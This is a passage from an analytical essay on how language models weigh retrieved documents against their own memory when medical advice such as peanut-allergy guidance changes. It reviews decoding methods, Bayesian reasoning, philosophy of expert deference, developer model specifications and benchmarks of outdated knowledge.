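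Such an answer can be appropriate. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) argues that whether a model should rely on a document or its own knowledge can depend on how the task is worded. If a user asks what a document claims, the model should report the claim even if it is false, but it should ignore the document if the user asks for the model's own knowledge. A parent who asks when a baby can eat peanut has specified neither source and wants the current advice.

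### Why no fixed rule works everywhere

Pham Van and Tran argue that neither memory nor documents deserve automatic trust. In their example, a system gains one point for a right answer, loses one for a wrong answer, and gets nothing for declining to answer. If memory is right on 70% of questions, a system that always uses memory averages 0.4 points. A system that always follows the document averages 0.8 points if 90% of the documents are right, but zero if only half are. Someone who knows how reliable the documents are can choose the better system in each setting, and will do at least as well as any rule that ignores this information.

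Measuring how strongly the document and memory disagree does not solve the problem, because the size of the disagreement does not depend on which is right. AdaCAD, a variant of context-aware decoding, pushes harder towards the document when the disagreement is larger. Pham Van and Tran tested it on 267 cases in which Llama 3.1 knew the answer and the document was wrong. Llama gave a wrong answer in 19.9% of them with ordinary decoding, 47.9% with context-aware decoding and 69.7% with AdaCAD. When the documents were right, AdaCAD had the best score of all the methods tested, so whether it helps depends on how reliable the documents are.

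What a system needs instead is an estimate of how likely each source is to be right before it compares them, and evidence that favours one over the other. Bayes' rule combines the two:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times likelier the evidence would be if one explanation were true than if the other were.

### A worked example

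If a model recalls a recommendation that was current three years ago, and a search turns up a notice that the advice has changed, how much should the model trust the notice?

A recommendation's age gives a first estimate of the chance that it has changed. Shojania and colleagues found that the median time until a systematic review needs updating is 5.5 years. If recommendations have the same median life, and the risk of change is the same every year, then about 69% are still in force after three years (0.5^(3/5.5)). So before the model reads any sources, there is about a 31% chance that its answer is out of date, which is odds of 31 to 69, or 0.45.

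A document is stronger evidence that advice has changed if a search is much more likely to find it after a real change than without one. Suppose, using numbers invented for this example, that a search would find a formal notice from the guideline panel 90% of the time if the advice had changed, and 5% of the time if it had not, perhaps because the notice concerned different patients. The notice is then 18 times as likely to turn up if the change is real. An anonymous blog post might turn up 90% of the time after a real change and 50% of the time without one, which makes it only 1.8 times as likely.

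| Step | Panel's notice | Blog post |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Odds of a change before reading | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Likelihood ratio | 18 | 1.8 |
| Odds after reading | 8.1 | 0.81 |
| Probability of a change | 89% | 45% |

A probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds, so the new advice has an 89% chance of being right after the panel's notice (8.1 / 9.1) and a 45% chance after the blog post (0.81 / 1.81). The model should adopt the new advice after reading the panel's notice. After reading the blog post, it should neither switch to the new advice nor simply repeat the old answer, as a fixed rule would have it do. The old answer is still slightly more likely to be right, but a 45% chance of error is a good reason to search again or tell the user about both answers.

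A second blog post of the same quality would raise the probability to roughly 60%, but only if its author had not copied the first. The starting odds matter just as much. COVID-19 drug recommendations have a median life of 335 days, so the chance of a change after three years would be about 90% before the model read anything. Even the 31% in the main example is somewhat high, since most updates do not reverse a conclusion.

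### Arbitrating by confidence

Current models do not come with reliable estimates of this kind, so researchers have looked for substitutes. The most common is the model's confidence, measured by the probability it assigns to its own words. In 2024, Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o answer each question with and without the document, then kept whichever answer had the higher average word probability. Accuracy rose from 61.5% to 69.3%. Answers written with a document nearly always had high probabilities, so the researchers then ranked each answer only against others written under the same condition, and accuracy reached 75.4%. After this correction, GPT-4o accepted false documents much less often, but its rate of wrongly keeping its answer from memory rose from 2.1% to 8.5%.

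Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, make this choice at every word. Using D and M as before, they give each word the score

score = M^(1 − τ) × D^τ

When τ is 0, the model answers from memory, and when τ is 1, it reads the document in the ordinary way. Values above 1 give the document extra weight, as context-aware decoding does. In tests, no single value worked well for every question. With τ at 0, Llama 3 8B correctly answered 92% of the questions where only its memory was correct, but only 2% of those where only the document was. With τ at 0.75, these figures were 18% and 71%.

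Their method therefore changes τ as the model writes. If the model's top word has a higher probability with the document than without it, τ goes above 1. Otherwise τ goes below 1, which shifts the model back towards memory. On questions where memory was right and the document was wrong, four models scored 1% to 5% with ordinary decoding and 16% to 33% with the new method, so even the best model still got two in three wrong. The method also lowered three of the four models' scores by two to four points on questions where the document was right.

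*TrustMargin* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for choosing between two complete answers from a model, one written from memory and one from retrieved passages. The method calculates two quantities from the model's word probabilities. The first is how probable the retrieved answer was without the passages, compared with the answer from memory. The second is how much the question and passages together support the retrieved answer, minus the support from the passages alone. The subtraction guards against favoring names that are merely prominent in the text. The method adds half of the second quantity to the first and keeps the retrieved answer if the total passes a fixed threshold. On two sets of questions, a Llama model with eight billion weights averaged 37.25 out of 100 from memory and 36.28 with retrieval. Choosing between the two answers raised the average to 42.61, though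 the method cannot help when both are wrong.

All three methods treat confidence as a sign of being right, but a model can be confident simply because it has read the same thing many times. This is a serious weakness when advice has been superseded. *Three Regimes* separates two sources of a model's certainty, which are how often a fact appeared in training and how consistently the text stated it. Advice that doctors and health agencies repeated for a decade would score highly on both, so the model would be most confident in the old answers that a new guideline needs to displace. The first quantity that Xu and colleagues calculate makes this worse, because it counts against a retrieved answer that is implausible according to the model's memory.

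Pham Van and Tran's system lets the user supply some of the missing information by setting how often the documents are likely to be right. Before answering a question, the system asks a model six times what it knows about it, on the assumption that the model will repeat real knowledge and vary its guesses. A small trained program turns these statements into estimated probabilities. The system then uses these and the user's setting to choose an answer or decline to give one. With a Qwen model, it scored 45.3 (the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones), compared with 29.4 for the best existing method.

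The mathematics behind the dial is sound, but the correct setting depends on the mixture of right and wrong documents, which nobody knows for a live web search. The system beat every rival at each mixture when the dial was set to match. It did not help when the model lacked the relevant knowledge. A repeated answer, like a confident one, can still be out of date, since a model trained on old leaflets would give the old peanut advice all six times.

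### When the documents disagree

A real search usually returns several pages, and some may be more out of date than what the model learned in training. Li, Khondaker and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, built a test of this from invented company records, so that models could not answer from memory. For each question, one document gave the current figure. Each of the others gave a figure that had been correct six months to three years earlier, a plausible false figure, or nothing relevant. No document carried a label such as "archived", and the outdated ones were written as though they were current.

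The researchers' method prompts the model to assess whether each document contains enough information to answer the question. At every word, it also measures how strongly each document favours one particular next word. It then shifts the answer towards the document that does best on both measures and away from the one that does worst. With five documents, the strongest model tested was right 21.5% of the time, up from 17.8% with ordinary decoding. With ten documents, the figures were 13.0% and 10.6%. The models tested were small, with up to 14 billion weights, and larger ones would probably do better.

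However, an outdated document passes both checks because it answers the question and is clear. Its date would have shown that it was outdated, since the correct documents were at most three months old and the outdated ones were at least six months old, but the researchers did not give the models the dates separately. On the open web, a recent date is weaker evidence that a document is current, because a clinic can repost a 2005 leaflet with today's date.

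## The case for deferring to current experts, and the case against

A model that has found the current guideline still has to decide how far to trust it. It might read the trials that the guideline panel relied on and reach a different conclusion. People who favour deference want the model to give the panel's answer anyway. Their opponents want it to treat the panel's view as one piece of evidence among others and to tell the user when it disagrees.

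### Why a model should usually give way

Experts often have evidence the model lacks. Before 2015, nobody could have worked out the LEAP trial's results by reasoning carefully from published papers. A model trained on those papers could only have called the question open, and it would have been wrong to insist on that once specialists had read the results. Specialists also treat patients, hear results before publication and know which research groups do careful work. Little of this reaches the text models learn from.

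Experts also have to answer for their advice. The panel behind the 2017 peanut guideline took public comments on its draft, and a doctor who gives reckless advice can lose their licence. People can sue or criticise a model's developer, but no specialist's reputation depends on any particular answer the model gives.

A model can't easily detect gaps in its knowledge, because text missing from its training leaves no trace. A model trained on text up to 2014 could summarise the research on peanut allergy fully and fluently without any hint that a decisive trial was about to appear. If it knew today's date, it could infer that something may have changed, but not what.

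When two parties disagree, the more reliable one is also more likely to be right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a panel is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions and a model on 70%, and that their errors are unrelated. Only the panel is right on 27% of questions, and only the model on 7%. So when they disagree, the panel is right about four times in five, and the model should defer unless it has a specific reason to think the case is an exception. The result reverses if the model is more reliable. If it were right 95% of the time, it would be right in about two out of three disagreements with the same panel.

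Linda Zagzebski argues in *Epistemic Authority* (2012) that a layperson should replace their own reasons on a question with an authority's belief, instead of weighing the two together, because weighing both lets in the errors of the less reliable party. Jennifer Lackey objects that someone who has put aside all other reasons cannot recognise when an authority has said something outrageous. She would treat experts as advisers, whose word is strong evidence but not the only evidence.

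### Why deference can preserve mistakes

Experts sometimes give firm advice on weak evidence, as the American Academy of Pediatrics did in 2000 when it told parents of high-risk infants to delay giving them peanut. A model that checked the evidence could have reported both the advice and the lack of support for it. It would have had no grounds for telling parents to feed peanut early, because nobody had tested that either. Independent judgement is easiest to defend when it lowers the model's confidence in the experts' answer without substituting a new one.

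Consensus can also lag behind strong evidence. The formal American guideline came almost two years after LEAP, and a model that waited for it would have withheld the best available evidence from parents whose babies were the right age at the time. Defenders of deference can fairly reply that professional societies had endorsed the findings in the meantime. A model that deferred to specialists in general, instead of to one official document, would have given the new advice sooner.

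When an official body changes its statement for reasons other than evidence, as critics say the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention did with its web page on autism in 2025, a model can contradict the agency and still defer to most specialists. But to defer to them, it has to judge for itself who the relevant specialists are.

A model that only repeats experts cannot correct them, and it may make their agreement look stronger than it is. If a doctor who is unsure about some advice asks a model, and it repeats what other doctors have written, the doctor may mistake the answer for an independent second opinion. Doctors who then write down the advice with more confidence add to the text that later models learn from.

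Disagreeing with experts looks safer than it is because people remember the dissenters who turned out to be right far more than those whose theories failed. In the 1980s, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren argued that a bacterium causes most stomach ulcers, contrary to prevailing opinion, and they later won a Nobel Prize. But they had new evidence from samples of patients' stomachs, which a model working from published text would not have had.

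### Choosing between experts

The philosopher Alvin Goldman studied a similar problem for laypeople in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), which asks how a novice can reasonably choose between two experts who contradict each other. For Goldman, an expert must have many more true beliefs about the subject than most people do and be able to apply that knowledge to new questions; a reputation is not enough. The novice cannot check this directly, but can look at each expert's arguments, credentials, track record, and any bias or interest in the answer, as well as how many other experts agree with each.

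Arguments help a novice less than one might expect. A novice who cannot check an expert's premises may have to go by performance, such as who answers objections. Goldman warns that quick, smooth replies may reflect only skill in debate. A language model has an advantage because it can read the technical arguments themselves, but it may still judge them badly. The models that Luo and colleagues tested mostly gave up correct answers when a realistic document argued for wrong ones.

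According to Goldman, once a novice knows what one expert believes, a second expert's agreement adds support only if the second would be more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. A guru's followers fail this test if they accept whatever the guru says, so counting them adds no support for the guru's claims.

The same reasoning applies to old medical advice. Suppose a panel is three times as likely to recommend delaying peanut if delay works than if it does not. Two panels that independently recommended delay would multiply the odds that it works by nine. But a clinic leaflet that copies the first panel would have appeared whether or not the panel was right, so it does not change the odds. A panel and a thousand such leaflets still multiply the odds by only three. A model trained on all thousand leaflets would probably be very confident in the advice, even though it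 all came from one panel.

Goldman suggests that experts' past records may be a novice's best evidence. Most people cannot follow the calculations behind a predicted eclipse, but anyone can see whether it happens at the stated time. Medical advice can rarely be tested so quickly. Fifteen years passed between the Academy's statement on peanuts and the trial that refuted it.

A model's own record is even harder to use as an argument for letting it disagree with experts. Researchers usually score medical answers against current expert advice, as *AusClinBench* did with Australian policy. If a model were right where the experts were wrong, its answer would be marked wrong, and nobody would know it had been right until the advice changed.

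### When agreement indicates knowledge

Goldman's novice faces experts who disagree, but in *When is consensus knowledge based?* (2013), Boaz Miller considers what to conclude when experts agree. Researchers may agree because they know something, but also because they share a bias or interest, or were lucky. Miller argues that people should trust a consensus when knowledge is the best explanation for it, and gives three conditions that make this likely. The researchers must mean the same things by their terms and share basic standards of evidence, or their agreement may be only verbal. Their view should appear to rest on several kinds of evidence that support the same conclusion. They should also come from varied social backgrounds, which makes it less likely that a shared bias or interest explains their agreement.

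The old peanut advice had weak evidence behind it. British and American bodies agreed on it, but this may have been because they shared an assumption that avoiding a food prevents allergy to it. A randomised trial, a comparison of Jewish children in Britain and Israel, and a later fall in diagnosed allergy all support today's advice. Any one of these could be misleading, but all three are unlikely to mislead in the same direction.

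A model could look for this pattern in published research, and finding it would be a better reason to defer than a count of experts. Miller's social condition would be harder to check, because papers seldom describe their authors' backgrounds or interests in enough detail. Miller's account also doesn't specify how fully each condition must be met, so it can help a model decide how much weight to give a consensus, but not exactly when to depart from one.

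### Why bad dissent is hard to identify

In *The Fight Against Doubt* (2018), Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann examine several ways of telling harmful dissent from useful dissent and find none reliable. This is a problem for developers who might hope to train a model to discount the harmful kind and take the useful kind seriously.

One proposal is to reject dissent that comes in bad faith, such as when a company pays scientists to spread doubt. But outsiders can rarely establish motives, and a scientist on a company's payroll may still point out a real error. The proposal also doesn't address sincere dissenters, who can do great harm too.

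Another proposal is to require dissenters to follow the accepted standards of their field and respond to criticism. De Melo-Martín and Intemann reply that scientists disagree about what the standards are and how much of a response is enough. Dissenters sometimes object to the standards themselves.

A third approach is to condemn dissent that imposes unfair risks on the public, for instance by delaying regulation of a dangerous product. Applying it means deciding which risks are acceptable and who should bear them, and people who agree on the facts can disagree about that. De Melo-Martín and Intemann worry that campaigns against bad dissent will also silence critics whom science needs. They would put more effort into making scientific institutions trustworthy and openly debating the values behind policies.

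These tests don't work well for a model's own dissent. A model has no consulting fees to declare, although its developer has commercial interests. It may also raise the same objection with the next user, even if a specialist answered it well in an earlier conversation.

### What developers ask of their models

Two leading developers have published rules that bear on the dispute. *Claude’s Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the character and conduct that Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, and Anthropic uses it to train them. The document leans towards independent judgement. Askell and colleagues want Claude's confidence to follow the evidence, even when this is "in tension with the positions of official scientific or government bodies". They want Claude to "disagree with experts when it has good reason to", and they regard deliberate vagueness to avoid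 controversy as a breach of honesty.

They also say Claude should be "wary of actively promoting its own views", because it talks with so many people at once that its influence could be far greater than any individual's. A mistaken model could give the same bad advice to anyone who asks, while a doctor's mistake misleads hundreds of patients. But a model that repeats a mistaken consensus reaches just as many people, so its scale is a reason for care both in disagreeing with experts and in deferring to them.

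Anthropic allows Claude much less independence in action than in opinion. Claude may voice disagreement, but it must not undermine legitimate human oversight, even when it is confident in its reasoning. The reason Askell and colleagues give is that training is imperfect and could leave a model with bad values or mistaken views. Supporters of deference could apply the same argument to medical advice, since parents may act on whatever the model tells them.

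The honesty rules also let a model report a view without endorsing it. Askell and colleagues say, for example, that Claude can explain what a tarot card means without discussing whether tarot works. They ask for more care where harm is possible, as with alternative medicine. A model asked what a panel recommends could likewise report the recommendation accurately without endorsing it. But a parent who asks when a baby can eat peanut wants to know what to do, so a model that doubts the panel's advice has to decide whether to say so.

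OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, has emphasized sources more. In an October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) asked its models to answer factual questions with "evidence-based information from reliable sources, emphasizing positions with the strongest scientific support". When there were several significant views, the models should give each one attention according to its "level of acceptance and evidential support". They could explain that a theory had no evidence, and should avoid false neutrality when there was no valid opposing view.

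The most widely accepted view is usually also the best supported, but not in the cases that matter most here. Just after LEAP, the best evidence favored early peanut feeding, but the guidelines did not yet recommend it. OpenAI's wording did not specify whether acceptance or evidence should count for more. For medical questions, the same version required models to inform users "without providing definitive advice that would be best given by a licensed professional". That is a sensible precaution, but it relies on the professional being up to date. A parent sent to a pediatrician in British Columbia in 2010 might well have received the old peanut advice.

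OpenAI has since revised the document. The current version, dated 29 October 2026, has five underlying values, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists honesty and transparency among them, including truthfulness about what a model knows and where it is uncertain. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new version with an earlier one and judged the two "philosophically and practically similar". He also found that OpenAI still relies on rules of action where Anthropic stresses character, and that this difference had, if anything, grown.

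Mowshowitz quotes a passage of the new text warning that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants "undermines human agency by substituting its own judgment". The warning is about people's choices, not medical facts, but it suggests a way to handle disagreement with experts. A model can tell a parent what the panel advises, explain why it has doubts, and leave the decision to the parent. This works less well when the parent cannot weigh the panel's advice against the model's doubts, which is Goldman's problem.

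### Experts of which year?

A model working from memory may rely on outdated expert opinion, a possibility both sides of the dispute tend to overlook. If it was trained mainly on text written before 2008, it would give parents the old peanut advice while still deferring to the experts in its training data. Training it to side more firmly with consensus would make this worse, because it might then treat the views of today's specialists as dissent.

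The earlier arithmetic gives a sense of how much this matters. Suppose again that today's panel is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions, and that it has reversed a share r of its answers since the model's text was written. If the reversed answers are as reliable as the rest, then

accuracy of the remembered consensus = 0.9 × (1 − r) + 0.1 × r

With no reversals, deferring from memory is right 90% of the time. With 10% of answers reversed it is right 82% of the time, and with 25% reversed, 70%, which is no better than the model's own judgement in the earlier example. Complete reversals in medicine are probably much rarer than that over a few years, judging by how seldom updated Cochrane reviews made major changes to their conclusions. A remembered consensus is therefore a good guide to most medical questions, but the model cannot identify the exceptions from memory.

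Independent judgement depends just as much on current information. However well a model reasoned about the peanut studies available in 2014, it would have needed to read the LEAP trial to reach today's answer.

The experts' current view is usually easier to find than the evidence. A panel publishes a dated recommendation of a few sentences, while the evidence may be spread across dozens of papers that a model must find and interpret. But if the panel is slow to update its recommendation, a model that looks up only the recommendation will be out of date too.

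## Is the cutoff date to blame, or the mass of older text?

A model that answers from memory repeats what experts believed in some earlier year, and two things could explain which year. One is the training cutoff. If a panel changes its advice after developers stop gathering text, the training data won't include the new advice. The other is the amount of older text. In this case, the training data includes the new advice, but the old advice appears much more often.

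The two explanations call for different remedies. Training a model on later text would supply the current answer if the cutoff date had excluded it, but would help much less if the answer was already in the training data and outnumbered by older pages.

### A sharp drop or a slow decline

In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) give an example that the cutoff easily explains. They asked Llama 3.1 indirectly whether factory workers with 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood needed any intervention. The model, whose training text ended in December 2023, applied older, laxer American thresholds and did not mention that the European Union had made 15 its limit in February 2024.

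If the cutoff were the whole explanation, models would do about equally well on all changes made before it, and accuracy would drop sharply for changes made after it. If older text were to blame, accuracy would start to fall years before the cutoff, because a later change leaves less time for people to write about the new advice. Suppose people have written about a medical question at a steady rate since January 2000, nobody deletes anything, and everyone adopts new advice the day it appears. A model with a cutoff of January 2024 would then learn from text in these proportions:

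| Advice changed in January | Share of text giving the new advice |
| --- | --- |
| 2012 | 50% |
| 2018 | 25% |
| 2022 | 8% |
| 2025 | none |

If writers published the same amount every year and adopted new advice immediately, advice that stood for ten years would remain in the majority of the accumulated text until ten years after its replacement. In reality, writers take time to adopt new advice, which lengthens the lag, and the amount of text published each year grows, which shortens it.

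But a slow decline would not prove that old text is displacing new text. A model might fail on recent advice just because that advice appears only a few times in its training data, and it might fail as badly if nobody had ever written anything that contradicted it.

### News events and new words

News events are a useful comparison because they have no superseded answers. Pęzik and colleagues chose 1,713 questions about events from 2021 to 2025, such as who was shot outside a New York hotel in December 2024, and had a language model score each answer from 0 to 2. A program then looked for dates when a model's average score changed abruptly. xAI's Grok 4 averaged 1.67 on events up to November 2024, its reported cutoff. Its score had collapsed by the January 2025 events, and it declined to answer 77% of the questions about events after the drop, compared with 6.5% before it.

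Some models also had an earlier, smaller drop. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 on events up to February 2023, 0.93 on events from then until December 2024, and 0.05 on later events. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that such a model was trained mainly on text up to early 2023 and then updated more lightly. But in five models from four companies, the earlier drop came at event dates within about a week of one another. This suggests that the cause was something the models shared, such as the same public web text, or a change in how hard the questions were.

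*TiEBe* (2025), which groups world events into periods of two or three years, also found a marked drop in the period that contained the models' cutoffs. According to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), a model's knowledge can extend a few months past its reported cutoff. An error of that size could make a sharp drop look gradual over a few months, but not over several years.

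New words have no older definitions to compete with, yet models learn them slowly. *KoAGE* (Kim, Jeon and Lee, 2026) tested whether 21 models could define recent Korean coinages, and dated each word by its first known use. The five models examined year by year could define only 13% to 30% of the words from their cutoff year. Some of those words may have appeared after the cutoff, but many must have been in use before it. The 13 commercial models averaged 34.7% on words from before their cutoffs and 11.1% on later ones. So a model can fail to learn something recent merely because little text mentions it.

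### Which Wikipedia a model remembers

*Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to date a model's knowledge without asking it questions. A model usually predicts text better if it has trained on that text. The researchers took 5,000 of the most edited Wikipedia pages and collected the version online in each month from April 2016 to April 2023. If a model predicts the May 2019 versions best, May 2019 is its effective cutoff for Wikipedia. The same model can have a different effective cutoff for another source.

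For each version, they calculated the model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p(i))

Here N is the number of tokens, and p(i) is the probability that the model gave to token i after reading the ones before it. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had been choosing among ten equally likely tokens. For each month, the researchers discarded the highest and lowest 2.5% of the results, since a page occasionally turns into a mere redirect, and averaged the rest. They then put every model on the same scale:

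relative perplexity = (this month − lowest month) / (highest month − lowest month)

The month that scores zero is the effective cutoff. Some of the curves are shallow, so several neighbouring months may fit almost as well.

The method gave the right date for models with simple training text. GPT-Neo, GPT-J and Pythia all trained on the Pile, a public collection that includes a March 2020 copy of Wikipedia, and their perplexity was lowest on Wikipedia text from that month. The dates for newer models were much further off. RedPajama's training text included a complete copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but the model best matched the Wikipedia of mid-2019.

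To find out why, Cheng and colleagues searched nearly four trillion tokens of training text for other copies of the same pages. For each page, they examined the ten closest matches and kept those that differed from a known version by less than 20% of their characters. They assigned each copy to the month whose version it most resembled. More than 80% of the copies in RedPajama's training text were versions from before 2023.

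AI models defend outdated views partly because new web crawls contain old pages. A 2023 crawl included Wikipedia text from as far back as 2016. FalconRW's developers removed every page on Wikipedia's own site from its training text, but the model still matched Wikipedia as of about January 2020 because other sites had copied Wikipedia's text.

The other reason is that programs for removing repeated pages miss many of them. One surviving pair of documents differed only in spacing, and others differed only in their citation numbers. The official 2023 copy of Wikipedia usually contained each page once, while older versions of the same page could appear many times. Clinic leaflets with the old peanut advice and copies of retracted papers could pile up in the same way.

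*Dated Data* includes a comparison that is close to a controlled experiment. It compares Pythia models trained on the Pile, which deliberately includes its March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times, with versions trained on the Pile with repeats removed. Both datasets ended at the same date, but without the repeats, the clear low point in March 2020 disappeared and the best match moved to an earlier date. How often each version of a text appears can therefore change a model's effective cutoff while its training cutoff stays the same.

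In 2026 van Adrichem and colleagues applied the method to five newer models from the Llama 3 and OLMo 2 families, all with a training cutoff of December 2023. The best matches fell between September 2018 and November 2020, three to five years before the cutoff. The year implied by the models' verb tenses was usually much closer to the cutoff, but it also depended on the mix of text. OLMo 2's developers trained it first on a large web collection and then on a smaller, more carefully chosen one. Between the two stages, the year at which its verbs switched tense moved from 2021 to 2023 in the smaller model and from 2022 to 2024 in the larger one. The counts of the relevant phrases also shifted toward later years from the first collection to the second.

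But perplexity measures how familiar a page's wording is, and most edits to a Wikipedia page don't change the answer to any question. A model could predict the 2019 wording best and still correctly name the winner of a 2022 election. Zhao and colleagues provide more direct evidence with experiments in which Llama 2 tended to give answers from about 2019.

### Reviews that changed their verdict

In *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) tested models on medical answers that changed at a known time. They collected the abstracts of all Cochrane reviews from 2000 to January 2024. A language model turned each review's objective into a question and its conclusion into one of three verdicts: "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information". The resulting set, MedRevQA, has 16,501 questions. Two annotators, one of them a physician, checked a sample of 100 and judged 95% of the questions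 and 92% of the verdicts correct.

Cochrane had reviewed 1,535 of the questions more than once, and the verdict had changed for 512 of them, or one in three. These 512 questions form a smaller set, MedChangeQA, and the annotators checked each of their verdicts. Bastian and colleagues found a major change in far fewer updated reviews, 2.8%, but Vladika and colleagues followed reviews through as many as nine versions and also counted modest changes. For example, a 2011 review of long-term antibiotics for preventing repeated urinary infections in children called for better trials. The 2019 version concluded that the drugs may help, though perhaps only a little, so the verdict changed from "not enough information" to "supported".

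Vladika and colleagues asked eight models for a verdict on each of the 512 questions, with no documents to consult. The models gave the outdated verdict between 32% and 41% of the time, and the researchers conclude that all eight rely on outdated knowledge.

That conclusion is too strong. With three verdicts to choose from, a model guessing at random would give the outdated one a third of the time. On 512 questions, its rate would fall between 29.3% and 37.4% in 95 tests out of 100. Only three of the eight models were above that range: Mistral 24B at 38.7%, GPT-4o at 39.4% and DeepSeek V3 at 40.6%.

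Even those three may only have tended to give cautious answers. "Not enough information" was the outdated verdict on 237 questions and the latest verdict on 160. A model with no medical knowledge that always gave this answer would match the outdated verdict 46% of the time and the latest verdict 31% of the time. If it always answered "supported" instead, it would match the outdated verdict 30% of the time and the latest 43%, so it would seem up to date.

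The researchers' other measure has the same weakness. They calculated each model's F1 score twice, once against the outdated verdicts and once against the latest ones. F1 rewards a model both for using a verdict correctly and for finding all the cases where it applies. Llama 3.3 scored 7.4 points higher on the latest verdicts, Qwen 2.5 scored 4.8 points higher on the outdated ones, and the other differences were three points or less. All the scores were between 26 and 37, which is about what guessing would produce.

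The full set of 16,501 questions gives better evidence. The average score of five models was lower for every year after 2016 than for any year before it. Vladika and colleagues put all the models' cutoffs in 2023. They point out that the cutoff could explain a drop in 2023 and 2024, but not one that began years earlier.

They also searched the public training text of OLMo 2 for the title of each review. The average number of mentions fell almost steadily with the year of publication, since older reviews have had longer to spread. This supports the older-text explanation, but it does not show that the reviews with the fewest mentions are the ones models get wrong. The questions in recent reviews may also be harder. OLMo 2, the one model whose training text they could search, gave the outdated verdict least often, in 32.0% of cases.

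When the prompt included the abstract of the top result from PubMed, a large database of medical papers, five models' F1 scores on the latest verdicts rose by 3 to 16 points. The highest score was still only 42.2, though the top result may often have been the wrong paper.

### Guidelines that panels revised

A better test would separate outdated answers from other mistakes. Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, did this with a set of questions called TempoMed-Bench. They gathered about 23,000 papers that might be guidelines and used a language model to link successive guidelines from the same organisation on the same topic. The model then extracted recommendations that had changed, and a second model checked that the old and new versions of each recommendation concerned the same patients and the same decision.

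This produced 721 questions, typically about an imaginary patient. Each names an organisation and the year of its guideline. The options are the current recommendation, the outdated one, two other recommendations that serve as distractors, and "I don't know". Each model answered every question in three arrangements, to reduce the effect of the order of the options. These are the results for five of the 14 models:

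| Model | Current | Outdated | Distractors | Don't know | Invalid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 70.7% | 15.1% | 2.9% | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.1% | 16.9% | 3.1% | 0.0% | 9.0% |
| GPT-4o | 45.0% | 7.6% | 1.7% | 36.7% | 9.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.9% | 25.3% | 14.0% | 5.6% | 0.2% |
| MedGemma 4B | 60.1% | 25.0% | 14.8% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

When the models chose a wrong recommendation, GPT-5 chose the outdated one 84% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B chose it 64% of the time. Picking at random among the three wrong recommendations would give 33%.

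Memory of old text may not be the only reason models choose the outdated answer. A language model wrote the other wrong answers, and some are easy to dismiss, such as automating a radiotherapy department's safety checks and skipping the risk analysis. The outdated answer was once a panel's considered advice, so someone who had never read the old guideline might also choose it.

Guan and colleagues then grouped the questions by the year of the current guideline. Accuracy fell roughly in a straight line as the guidelines became more recent, with no sharp drop at the models' cutoffs. The researchers suggest that newer guidelines appear less often in training text than established ones, which other papers have cited for years.

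That would explain the decline before the cutoff, but not why there is no drop at the cutoff. A model can't have read a guideline that didn't exist when its training text ended, so both explanations predict a drop there. It probably doesn't appear partly because the evidence often comes out before the guideline. A model with a 2016 cutoff, for example, could have learned of the LEAP results and given the 2017 peanut advice. A capable model can also work out some answers from the options. And the 721 questions cover guidelines from 2008 to 2026, an average of only 38 per year, so random variation could hide a modest drop.

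### Worse at the past than the present

If old text dominated what models retain, they should recall old guidelines well. Guan and colleagues tested this by changing the year in each question to the earlier guideline's year, which made the outdated option correct. Accuracy fell to between 25% and 54% of its level on current guidance. Even GPT-5 was right only about 38% of the time.

The researchers suggest that models may forget older knowledge during training. A simpler explanation is that models often learn advice without its date. Leaflets from 2005 that tell parents to wait until age three seldom label this as the advice for 2005. The patient and the options in these questions also stayed the same when the year changed, so a model that ignored the year would keep choosing the current recommendation. GPT-5 would have been right about 17% of the time if it had ignored the year. It scored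 higher than that, so it made some use of the year.

Another of their tests shows how weak this sense of dates is. For guidelines with exactly two versions, the researchers asked, for each year from 2000 to 2026, whether a model agreed with the old recommendation and with the new one according to the guideline then in force. Correct answers would switch from old to new in the year of the revision. GPT-5's answers did so in 3.6% of cases. In 12.7%, they accepted the new recommendation and rejected the old one for every year, including years before the new one existed. The reverse never happened. In 78.2%, they fitted none of the patterns the researchers had defined.

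So these models are not simply stuck in the past, but the older-text explanation does not require them to be. Some of the revisions in the set date from as early as 2008, and new advice of that age has had many years to outnumber the old, so the explanation predicts outdated answers mainly where the revision is recent. Counting how often models choose the outdated option for each guideline year would test this directly, but Guan and colleagues report only accuracy by year.

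### What search tools added

Guan and colleagues also gave GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 access to search. They tried ToolUniverse, a collection of tools for searching biomedical sources, and Biomni, a general research agent for biomedicine.

| System | Current guidance | Past guidance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 alone | 78.1% | 27.4% |
| GPT-4.1 with ToolUniverse | 76.9% | 30.9% |
| GPT-4.1 with Biomni | 79.2% | 29.6% |
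| GPT-5 alone | 79.7% | 37.7% |
| GPT-5 with ToolUniverse | 85.3% | 51.9% |
| GPT-5 with Biomni | 76.6% | 43.6% |

Without tools, both models score higher here than the 71% they reached in the main test. This comparison may leave out invalid answers and "I don't know", which would explain almost all of the difference. In the main test, GPT-4.1 gave the current advice in 71.1% of all its answers, but in 78.1% of those that chose a recommendation. If so, the table would not show whether search also changed how often a model declined to answer.

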